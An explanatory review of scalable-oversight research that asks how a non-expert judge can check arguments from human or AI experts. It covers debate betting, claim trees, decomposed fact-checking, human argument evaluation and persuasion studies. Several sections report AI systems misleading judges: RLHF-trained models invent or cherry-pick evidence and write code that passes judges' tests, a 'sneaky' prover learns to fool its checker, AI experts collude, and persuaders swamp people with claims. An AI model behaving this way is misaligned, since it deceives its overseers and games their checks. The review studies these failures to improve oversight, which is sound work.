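Much of this saving depends on the experts settling disputes without Judy. Suppose each thinks they have a 60% chance of winning. Each would then risk up to $150 to win $100, so Judy could keep $50 whichever of them wins. They would do better to find out first which of them is overconfident. They could do more research, ask another expert, or give Judy a few points for her opinion on one key issue.

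In Christiano's example, two experts disagree about how many trees there are in North America, a subject Judy knows nothing about. In the easiest case, both experts know all the facts and one of them, Alice, wants to mislead Judy. The experts split the total into Canada, the United States and Mexico, split the United States at the Mississippi, and continue until they disagree about the number of trees on one hill, which Judy can settle. Alice knows she would lose there, so she shouldn't bet much on the lie at any level.

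Real experts would know different things and combine several methods of estimating, so they might honestly disagree at every level. If they can agree on a number after sharing what they know, Judy uses that number. Otherwise, she uses their odds to judge how uncertain to be.

### When the bets mislead

The bets are about Judy's beliefs, not trees, so if she tends to fall for a certain bad argument and both experts know it, the odds will converge on her mistake. This is a bigger problem with the minimum wage than with trees, which somebody can go and count.

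The bets also don't help when both experts are wrong in the same way, since neither will bet against the other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* gives some idea of how often discussion can end in agreement. It used 620 expert-level questions, chosen so that exactly one of two AI consultants started with the right answer. After at most five rounds, the consultants agreed at least 96% of the time, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases.

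The two weak judges were right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after a debate. This is a large improvement, but a judge who adopted the first answer of the better consultant in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time. In roughly a third of cases, the consultant who had been right gave in and both settled on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap. The consultants' stated confidence would have given Judy little warning, because judging by the published calibration scores it was only slightly lower when they were wrong. The experiment also left out questions on which both consultants started with the same wrong answer, where they would have had nothing to discuss.

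The problem is worse when the experts share an interest. If Alice and Bob both gain when Judy believes something false, or if Alice can pay Bob outside the scheme to keep quiet, there will be no dispute for Judy to hear. Because Judy takes a cut of every dispute, Alice and Bob have a reason to look for such a deal. Two copies of the same AI model might make the same mistakes without any deal. Judy could check some undisputed claims at random, but like any spot check, this works well only if a false conclusion requires many false claims.

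The scheme also assumes that experts bet sensibly. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten AI models debate policy questions and privately bet on their chances of winning. The average bet rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chance above 75%, so both should have accepted 3:1 odds. Even when models debated copies of themselves and knew their chance was exactly 50%, their average bet rose to 57% by the end.

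With experts like these, the odds would seldom converge, and Judy would have to hear nearly everything until one of the experts had no more points to make. But the models dated from early 2025 or before, and there was no penalty for bad bets. Training them on the results of their bets might fix much of this problem.

### Trials of parts of the scheme

There doesn't seem to be a published trial of the whole scheme. *Part 2: Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes the closest trial with people, which paid forecasters to predict a judge's conclusions and had the judge check a random selection. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for testing claims made in books. She chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, and 19 forecasters predicted what she would conclude about each after researching it for about 45 minutes. They didn't know which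 claims she would investigate, so they had a reason to work on all of them. She then researched eight of the ten in six hours.

The forecasters' combined predictions scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to a claim that turns out to be true. Van Nostrand's guesses, made in three minutes per claim before the research, scored about as badly as giving such a claim a 5% chance. A second group, recruited from an online platform for small paid tasks, did no better than those guesses, though its members didn't know whose conclusions they were predicting.

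Getting a prediction from the 19 forecasters cost an estimated 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. That may be acceptable for Christiano's purpose, since he cares more about saving the judge's time than the experts'. The forecasters could have worked on 100 claims while she still checked only eight. But she read their sources and reasoning, with their opinions removed, before she decided, so they may have partly caused the conclusions they predicted. The trial also measured agreement with Van Nostrand, so a mistake that she and the forecasters shared would have counted as a success.

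In a related scheme called market making, one AI model states a probability and another gives the argument it predicts will move that probability most. They repeat this until the probability stabilises. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried it with 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Compared with the first answer, accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set and fell in 22, and most of the larger gains came from one family of models. The same model played both roles, and Gho and colleagues assumed good faith on both sides, so the trial gives little evidence about claim (c), which has to hold for dishonest experts too.

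### Judging one step at a time

Even if Judy examines the right parts, her verdicts on them have to add up. The research organization Ought tested this with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), which used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert:

1. An expert reads a review and writes a claim about it that is clearly true or clearly false, meaning that the expert puts its probability at 90% or more, or at 10% or less. One example is that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.
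2. The expert supports the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations, even if the claim is false.
3. A second expert adds quotations that are meant to undermine each step.
4. Judges who haven't read the review each look at one step. They estimate how likely a subclaim is given the quotations, or how likely the main claim is if all the subclaims are true.
5. The main claim passes only if every step passes, so the weakest step decides.

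Ought analyzed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments, some of them on simpler versions of the trees. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. Depth 2 added the subclaims, which gave 207 steps in total, or about four per tree.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
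| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The counts for the two simpler versions include two extra trees. Of the 11 claims accepted at depth 2, 10 were true, a precision of 0.91. Recall, the share of true claims accepted, was only 0.42.

Even these figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. At depth 2, a step passed if its 1st-percentile judgment, close to the lowest anyone gave, was above 23%. A tree received about 32 judgments on average, and a single very sceptical one could get it rejected. This rule accepted almost no false claims, but it rejected more than half of the true ones. Each further check gives a true claim another chance to fail by mistake, as repeated questions to a single expert do.

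A more natural-looking rule, which used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, had a precision of 0.60, recall of 0.50 and accuracy of 0.59. Rejecting every tree would have been right 51% of the time, so this rule added very little. With the median judgment and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55. Judges disagreed widely about most steps. They also tended to believe them, and the average judgment was above 50% for most steps, including those whose claim was false.

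We can't tell from the experiment whether depth 2 is better than depth 1, because the results were close and some judges at depth 2 saw more text. Ought lists other weaknesses. Its own employees wrote the claims and built the trees, and they chose claims that suited a tree of this size. The instructions changed slightly during the experiment, and some judges saw several steps of the same tree.

### Why false claims got through

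Ought examined the nine false claims that had passed under the more natural-looking rule. In eight, judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing, and in eight (mostly the same ones), the individual steps were too complicated.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement was reaching the world despite a ban in China. He was actually glad that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history. According to the subclaims, he emphasized the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. These subclaims look like good support, but none of them established that he was glad about the politics.

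The second expert may well have seen the problem, but he could reply only with quotations, and the review contained no statement of what the argument had left out. Ought proposed letting people write rebuttals as claims of their own. The expert could then have written "nothing here shows that he was glad about the political statement". This seems like the right fix and would have taken little work, but Ought hadn't tested it.

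Quotations could also mislead when taken out of context. A false claim that a film was about high-school activists relied on phrases in which the reviewer called the film's characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that he meant immature adults, but the evidence was scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters of text, and a rebuttal could quote only 200.

Twelve true claims failed. Mistakes by the people who built the trees contributed in eight cases. In six, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to make a convincing small tree. For example, a paragraph about a film's scenes can make it clear that the reviewer likes the film, although no single sentence praises it.

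### Do all arguments come apart?

That paragraph illustrates the general objection that some arguments may not divide into steps that people can check independently, because the evidence is convincing only as a whole. For example, a doctor may be confident in a diagnosis because she has seen thousands of patients, but be unable to name the features that matter.

Even when an argument can be split into parts, the parts can interact. Suppose a company has $1 million and Alice claims that it can afford four machines costing $300,000 each. For each machine, she offers the subclaim that the company can afford it. All four subclaims are true, but the main claim is false. A judge who sees only one subclaim can't notice the problem, and a judge who sees only the four subclaims may also miss it. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems that check claims by splitting them up. If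 the split is wrong, the final verdict can be wrong even when the verdict on every subclaim is right.

Another objection is that people who each spend half an hour on one piece of a hard problem can't work out how best to divide it. Someone who thinks about the problem for months can answer a question and learn from the answer that a different question would have been better. Finding good questions may be most of the work. People with only half an hour also can't learn a concept that takes weeks of practice.

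This last objection seems strong against schemes where many people with little time must solve a problem together. It is weaker against claim trees, because the experts have already found the right questions and Judy only has to check what they built. This is claim (a) again, that checking an argument is easier than producing one.

Mathematics shows how well this can go. Let $T$ be a 7-by-7 matrix, and let $I$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every column of numbers unchanged. Suppose Alice claims that no power of $T^2+T+I$ consists entirely of zeros. She can divide her proof like this:

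- There are a number $\lambda$ and a nonzero column $v$ with $Tv=\lambda v$.
- Therefore $(T^2+T+I)v=(\lambda^2+\lambda+1)v$.
- $\lambda^2+\lambda+1=(\lambda+\tfrac12)^2+\tfrac34$, which is greater than zero.
- Each multiplication by $T^2+T+I$ therefore multiplies $v$ by the same positive number, and the result is never zero.

If Bob disputes the third step, Judy can settle it with school algebra, without knowing what a matrix is. For the first step, she can look up a theorem without understanding its proof. The last step needs only the fact that the number is positive, so someone checking it can ignore where the number came from. Good divisions often let Judy use the result of one part without understanding how that part works.

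Alice can repair the argument about the machines in a similar way. She replaces "the company can afford this machine" with the price of each machine and adds a step that compares the total with the budget. So an argument that seems indivisible may just need to be divided differently. Ought also expected larger trees to capture more of the nuance in cases like the film reviews.

Another, simpler reply is that a part that doesn't divide is a problem only if Judy can't examine it whole. Most people could read the disputed review in about five minutes, and Ought kept it from the judges because it wanted to learn about arguments too long to read. But Judy can't examine evidence like the doctor's thousands of patients whole, so she probably has to rely on the doctor's track record. Nobody knows how many important arguments are like the proof and how many are like the diagnosis, and we can't find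 out from an experiment with 49 small trees.

### Claim trees built and checked by AI

AI models can build and judge such trees much faster than Ought's participants could, and several recent systems avoid some of the restrictions in Ought's design. In *ART* (2026), a model writes arguments for and against a claim, and then for and against those arguments, so rebuttals aren't limited to quotations. In *MArgE* (2025), several models each build a tree of this kind, and the system merges similar arguments and scores the result. In *ToE* (2026), a model splits a claim into two to four weighted subclaims and adds more where the evidence is too unreliable. All three systems combine graded scores, so one weak argument doesn't automatically defeat a claim. This suits claims with several independent lines of support, but the score for a proof should be determined by its weakest step.

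Splitting a claim into subclaims doesn't reliably make the verdict more accurate. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no consistent improvement across texts of different lengths and checkers of different strengths. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They split 399 complicated claims posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 subclaims, and human annotators marked the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each one. Splitting clearly helped an AI model judge the whole claim when each subclaim came with its own evidence. When the researchers instead repeated all the evidence after every subclaim, splitting didn't help and often made the model's judgments worse.

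In the most favourable condition, the model also received the right verdict on every subclaim. When another model supplied those verdicts and made mistakes, wrongly marking a subclaim as unverified did less damage than giving a confident wrong verdict. Judges who see only one part of a tree should therefore probably abstain when they are unsure.

Somebody has to read everything to match evidence to subclaims. If Alice does this, she can leave out whatever hurts her case.

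A safer option is to divide the questions but let every judge see all the evidence. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, tested this with AI judges that graded work against long lists of requirements. One list had 116 requirements for an attempt to replicate a research paper. They measured agreement with human experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When Claude Opus 4.8 graded all 116 requirements at once, kappa was 0.60, and more computation didn't help. When separate runs each graded a small group of requirements, with the same total computation, kappa was 0.79.

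The gain was smaller for legal work, where kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.66 with the same amount of computing. On 22 questions about the quality of clinical trials, dividing the list helped Haiku 4.5 but not two stronger models, which could apparently handle all 22 at once. Dividing the list also didn't help when a judge could settle each item by reading a small piece of code. In one comparison, judging requirements in groups of 32 produced better agreement with the experts than judging them one at a time, and needed about one twenty-third as much input.

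Akhter and colleagues found that repeated evidence does harm, but they repeated it inside one long prompt, whereas Akinwande and colleagues started separate runs that each had only a few verdicts to give. In Akinwande and colleagues' tests, people had also written the list of requirements beforehand. The results show that dividing a long checklist helps, but they don't show that an AI model can turn an open-ended argument into a good one.

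AI models also make the mistakes that Ought found among people. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which a model did not split a claim with several parts and accepted it on evidence for only some of them. Splitting claims more finely might fix that, but it helps less when the evidence conflicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines AI judges that declare a claim true or false when they should report that the evidence points both ways. Having them break down the evidence first corrected 42% to 55% of these verdicts, depending on the model. One model dropped 17 unjustified verdicts but wrongly reported a conflict in 11 new cases, so it had mostly become more likely to report a conflict whether or not there was one.

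A computer program can check some properties of a claim tree without a judge. *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025) describes how a developer trained a small model to reconstruct arguments from texts, using about 40 automatic checks as rewards. For instance, a program can test whether a conclusion follows logically from the premises, or whether every marked passage in the text corresponds to a claim in the tree. The model learned to write out arguments as premises and conclusions, and later to put them into formal logic. It did not learn the harder task of doing this while also marking the source text consistently.

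The developer then gave the model a text arguing that school uniforms reduce crime. The text reported that assaults in one Californian district had fallen by 34% after schools introduced uniforms. The model wrote a numbered argument with premises about bullying and a sense of belonging and a conclusion about crime, but did not connect the two. When the developer asked for the missing link, the model added that a positive school environment makes schools safer. It never used the crime figures. Someone who saw only the numbered argument could have noticed the gap between bullying and crime, but could not have known that the text contained better evidence.

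## How well do people judge arguments they could not make?

All the procedures described so far leave some part of the argument for someone to judge. In many of them that someone is a person, so those procedures are limited by how well people judge arguments. Philosophers and psychologists studied this ability long before anyone needed it to supervise AI.

### Choosing between two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject that she trusts, so she can't test the experts against what she already believes. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in an expert as blind. Goldman replied that she can have good reasons to think one expert's reasons are better than the other's, even if she can't follow either expert's reasons. He listed five places where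 she might find them:

- the arguments that the experts give
- how many other experts agree with each
- credentials and other assessments by people who know the field
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Goldman doesn't discuss AI, and most of this evidence is weaker when the expert is an AI model.

The novice can seldom settle the matter from the arguments themselves, because they rest on claims she can't assess, but she can watch how the experts respond to each other. If Alice rebuts everything Bob offers and Bob never rebuts Alice, Alice probably knows more. Goldman also treats quick, smooth replies as a sign of expertise, but a much weaker one, since a well-coached witness can give them too. A language model can write a fluent reply to any objection within seconds, whether or not it has a good one, so Judy can't learn much about the model from either sign.

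For agreement among experts, Goldman gives a calculation. Let $H$ be the disputed claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the first and the second expert believing it. The weight of their combined opinion is

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \lnot H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X, H)}{P(Y\mid X,\lnot H)}.$$

Suppose the first expert has an 80% chance of believing the claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The expert's belief is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so a novice who started at 50% should move to 80%. If the second expert repeats whatever the first believes, their agreement is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and the novice should stay at 80%. If the second expert is equally accurate and reached the same view independently, the two experts' agreement is 16 times as likely if the claim is true, and the novice should move to 94%.

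Asking the same AI model twice is close to asking the follower, except that a model's answers are partly random and tend to vary more when it is guessing. Two matching answers are therefore some evidence that the model isn't guessing, but they don't help rule out a mistake it makes every time. Models from different companies are more independent of each other, though they learned from much of the same text.

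Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting how many people are on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that followers' opinions are not always worthless. If a follower chose her guru carefully, her choice is some evidence that the guru is usually right. A copy of an AI model did not choose the model it agrees with, so its agreement does not provide this kind of evidence.

Credentials are also weaker evidence of ability for an AI model than for a person. A person who passes a medical exam has usually picked up many skills that the exam doesn't test, but we can't assume the same of a model that passes it.

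Evidence of bias can be very useful for judging human experts. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. Such evidence helps a novice choose between two experts only if one is less biased than the other. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do if all the experts may be biased, or if she can't tell which ones are, and suggests that this is often our situation. Someone who listens to two copies of a model that its developer trained to win people's approval is in the same situation.

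Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people could predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the prediction was right. A car owner who can't diagnose a fault can still tell whether the car runs after the repair. Track records are easier to collect for AI, since testers can ask a model thousands of questions in an afternoon. But the record goes out of date quickly because developers keep replacing their models, and a new model may fail where the old one didn't.

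### Are people better judges than arguers?

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber propose that the main function of human reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments in communication. Listeners gain a lot from what others tell them, but dishonest speakers can exploit them. Listeners therefore need to check whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what they already believe. If they don't accept a claim on trust, the speaker can still persuade them by showing that it follows from things they do accept.

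If this is right, people can afford to be lazy when they produce arguments, because a listener will object if the first attempt is too weak. They can't afford to be lazy about other people's arguments. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this with a trick:

1. Participants solved five short logic problems, choosing from five answers each time, and wrote down their reasons.
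2. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and with a different answer and argument from "another participant". They could change their minds.
3. On the fourth problem, the researchers swapped the two. Participants saw their own answer and argument presented as somebody else's, and were told that they had given a different answer.

In the first experiment, 56% of those who didn't notice the swap rejected their own argument. In a second experiment, 58% did. They were also fairly good at rejecting the right ones, as this table shows:

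| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who didn't notice | 108 | 86 |
| Accepted their own argument for a right answer | 59% | 57% |
| Accepted their own argument for a wrong answer | 34% | 31% |

The share of participants who had the right answer rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second. By contrast, writing their own arguments hardly helped them. In the second experiment, participants first gave a quick answer to each problem and could change it when they wrote their reasons. On the problem that the researchers later used for the swap, participants changed 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

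The main criticism is that the researchers left out the participants who said they had spotted the trick. These were about half of the total, and they had more often solved the problem correctly. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* mentions a sceptical interpretation, that some of the rest weren't paying much attention to the problems or their own answers.

This criticism weakens the figures of 56% and 58%, because participants who simply kept the answer the screen showed as theirs were counted as rejecting their own argument. But inattention alone doesn't explain why people accepted good arguments much more often than bad ones. Many who claimed to have noticed the change may not have, since only 32% of them in the first experiment could say which problem had been changed.

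The experiments support claim (a), that checking an argument is easier than producing one, for arguments the judge could have made. The participants judged arguments they had written a few minutes earlier, so we can't infer that they would do equally well with an argument they couldn't have written, let alone one designed to fool them. Even with their own arguments, they accepted about a third of the wrong ones.

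Dogramaci (2020) objects in *What is the Function of Reasoning?* that Mercier and Sperber's evolutionary story relies on a claim about evolutionary advantage that they didn't adequately defend. Judy can mostly ignore this dispute, since she cares about how well people judge arguments, not why they evolved to do so.

A more important problem for her is that people apply their high standards selectively. Edwards and Smith found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996) that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, look harder for objections to them, and judge them weaker. Trouche and colleagues accept this, and expect people to evaluate an argument carefully mainly when they disagree with its conclusion.

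People's prior beliefs can have a large effect on how they rate arguments. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* had participants rate arguments like those on social media and measured their beliefs about eight claims. According to PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, whether an argument agreed with a participant's beliefs affected the ratings about three times as much as its quality did. Whether participants stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments made no apparent difference. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one successful replication in its entry *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role on perceived argument*.

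Judy might be less biased on a technical subject she has no opinion about, but she would also have fewer beliefs to check the argument against. And an AI model that has learned what she believes could avoid her scrutiny by telling her what she already thinks.

### Picking the better of two arguments

The SWARM project, funded by an American intelligence research agency, tested this more directly and on a wider range of problems. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, report that teams of 5 to 21 people spent up to 48 hours on problems such as solving logic puzzles, working out where somebody took a photograph, and estimating the number of candies in a jar. The teams wrote 279 explanations of their answers, averaging 162 words. Judges then saw a problem and two explanations, and chose the better justified one.

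When one of the two answers was more accurate, 218 lay judges chose its explanation 62.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Six experts, who had postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning and had taught logic, chose it 74.4% of the time, but they judged only nine of the problems. On those nine, a slightly different analysis put the experts about ten percentage points ahead, at 76% compared with 66% for lay judges.

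Lay judges took a median of 9 seconds per choice and experts took 14, though both groups had usually read both explanations before in other pairs. A few minutes of thought might have improved the results.

Accuracy varied enormously between problems:

| Problem | Average share correct among the teams | Lay judges chose the better answer | Experts chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual pattern puzzle | 94% | 98% | 93% |
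| Criticizing an argument | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Identifying an object | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| Logical reasoning | 61% | 60% | 72% |
| Simple probability | 7% | 52% | 44% |

Lay judges chose the better answer only 36% of the time on a second problem about criticizing an argument, below the 50% expected from guessing. The experts didn't judge this problem.

The probability problem shows how an explanation can look more rigorous than it is. A stranger comes from one of two groups, A and B, each with 100 members. In group A, 20% have a flying licence, and in group B, 60% do. The stranger has no licence. How likely is he to belong to group A?

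One team answered by counting. There are 80 people without a licence in group A and 40 in group B, so the answer is 80 out of 120, or 67%. Another team wrote a longer explanation that defined several probabilities, cited Bayes' theorem and got 25%. The arithmetic is correct, but 25% is the probability for somebody with a licence, and the question asks about somebody without one. A judge who recognizes the theorem and checks the multiplication will miss this error unless she goes back to the question.

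Length was also a surprisingly good guide to accuracy. Marcoci and colleagues calculated how often each explanation won its comparisons and how strongly this correlated with accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.41 when experts judged and 0.34 when lay people did. Word count alone had a correlation of 0.27. Longer explanations probably reflect more work when people are trying to get the right answer, but length would stop being a good guide if people wrote long explanations in order to win.

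SWARM's judges had an easier task than Judy in two ways. The teams weren't trying to deceive anyone, and the judges only had to choose between two explanations. Judy often has to decide whether an argument is good enough without another to compare it to.

### Errors planted in papers

Scientific reviewers do have to assess a single argument, and several researchers have tested them by planting errors in papers. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent an invented paper with ten major errors to the reviewers of a medical journal. About two-thirds didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues sent reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three papers, each with nine major errors inserted. On average, the reviewers reported about three of the nine, and a short training course made little difference.

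These figures probably understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may not bother to list the rest. But reviewers have much more relevant knowledge than Judy, and many could have written such a paper themselves.

More reviewers would help, but perhaps less than one might hope. If three reviewers each had an independent one-in-three chance of catching any given error, together they would miss $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, of the errors. The true share would be higher, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch, so reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

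### When training rewards approval

Unlike the people who wrote these papers and explanations, an AI model trained on human feedback effectively practises on its judges, because training reinforces whatever people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects the judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They compared each model before and after fairly ordinary training, and didn't instruct the models to deceive anyone.

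In one task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited online then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but a typical one had about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The other task was programming. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

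Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their answers more often and judged them less accurately:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
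| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up by 18.3 points |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time on questions with two possible answers, so they would have done better to ignore the model and guess.

The passage models had learned to pick out convenient evidence or invent it, and to build consistent arguments for false answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for. Its programs, even when partly wrong, also passed the tests that the judges wrote.

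For the programming tasks, Wen and colleagues based the reward on automatic tests instead of human approval. They had noticed in a pilot study that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. Developers can't solve the problem just by replacing human approval with automatic checks, because any check that covers only part of what they want lets the model satisfy the check and neglect the rest.

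A method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity also failed. It had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did no better than chance on these models, whose misleading answers were an accidental result of training.

The experiment has limits. The models were small even by 2024 standards and may not have been able to become much more accurate. A model that can't find the right answer may be able to earn more reward only by sounding right, while a stronger model might earn it by answering correctly. The three-minute limit also made the passages very hard to judge, and the payments in the programming task discouraged judges from saying they were unsure.

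Even so, later work suggests that stronger models can have this problem too. In the 2026 debate-training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a much more capable model with no opponent learned to deceive an AI judge.

### Training for answers that are easier to check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weak judge can check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. A small model learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A stronger model alternated between a helpful role, where it earned rewards for convincing the small model with correct solutions, and a sneaky role, where it earned them for doing so with wrong solutions. The small model then trained on solutions from both roles.

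Although the training used only an AI judge, people with little time became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The same process therefore produced both a model that is easier to check and one that is better at fooling people, so a developer who uses this method has to be sure of deploying the helpful one. The method needs problems with a definite answer to assign rewards, and it is unclear how far the result extends beyond them.

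Later researchers tried to get guarantees for individual answers instead of better answers on average. Zhang and colleagues describe the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues (2025), in which a trained model must prove each answer correct to a fixed checking program. The designers write this program by hand, and it must reject wrong answers with high probability whatever the model does. Training only affects how often the program accepts the model's right answers. This is an interactive proof with a learned prover, so it requires the same kind of precise task description.

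Most explanations people get from AI models come with no such check. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues asked people to verify factual claims using either an AI model's explanations or search results. People who used the explanations were faster than those who used search results and about as accurate overall, but they tended to believe explanations that were wrong. Showing them explanations for both verdicts reduced this problem but didn't make them clearly more accurate than people who used search results.

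Changing what the judge does may help more. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that "cognitive forcing", such as making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations alone. They also cite Fok and Weld, who argue that AI assistance improves decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. An explanation that quotes a line from a document meets this condition if Judy can look up the line, but an explanation that just sounds reasonable does not.

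### Persuasion by volume

Wen's models were small and were trained with particular kinds of judge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested leading AI models against very skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Other participants had a neutral chat for comparison.

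| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13.9 points |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they improved so little that it could have been chance. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each person in these debates was, and nobody scored above the AI's average.

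The AI models' advantage seems to come mostly from quantity. They wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its conversations contained about 12 factual claims instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. With just 13 group averages, this comparison can't show that false claims are as persuasive as true ones. But participants seem to have been very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up, with a correlation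 of 0.05.

The experiment shows that an AI model can change people's views a lot by giving them more claims than they can check, and that people don't reliably discount the false ones. It doesn't measure how often people reach wrong verdicts, because nobody can look up the right answer to most policy questions. A participant who changed her mind may have improved her view. Some of the AI models also made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

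The effect extended to behaviour. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of this persuasion wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points among people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This fading may be reassuring about political opinions, but Judy usually has to give her verdict soon after hearing the argument, when the effect is strongest.

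A limit on length is the most obvious defence, and several of the debate experiments used one. It would give Judy fewer claims to check in the same time and remove most of an AI persuader's advantage over a person. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion, so we don't know whether shorter messages would also make her verdicts more accurate. A strict limit can also cut evidence she needs, as when Ought's experts had only 200 characters to show that a quotation was misleading.

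## Can AI models do the checking?

An AI model can read a long argument in seconds and doesn't get tired. If people have too little time to judge what AI models write, Judy could hand the checking to another model or use one as an assistant. How much this helps depends partly on whether models can recognize right answers that they can't reliably produce.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned claim (a), that checking is easier than producing, into a number. They had a model answer each question 128 times and then score each of its own answers. They threw away the answers with low scores and compared the accuracy of the rest with the accuracy of the whole set. The difference is the generation-verification gap:

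$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the accepted answers} - \text{accuracy of all answers}.$$

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. When it checks these answers, it accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 64% are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 24 percentage points. The gap would be zero if the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative if it accepted wrong ones at a higher rate.

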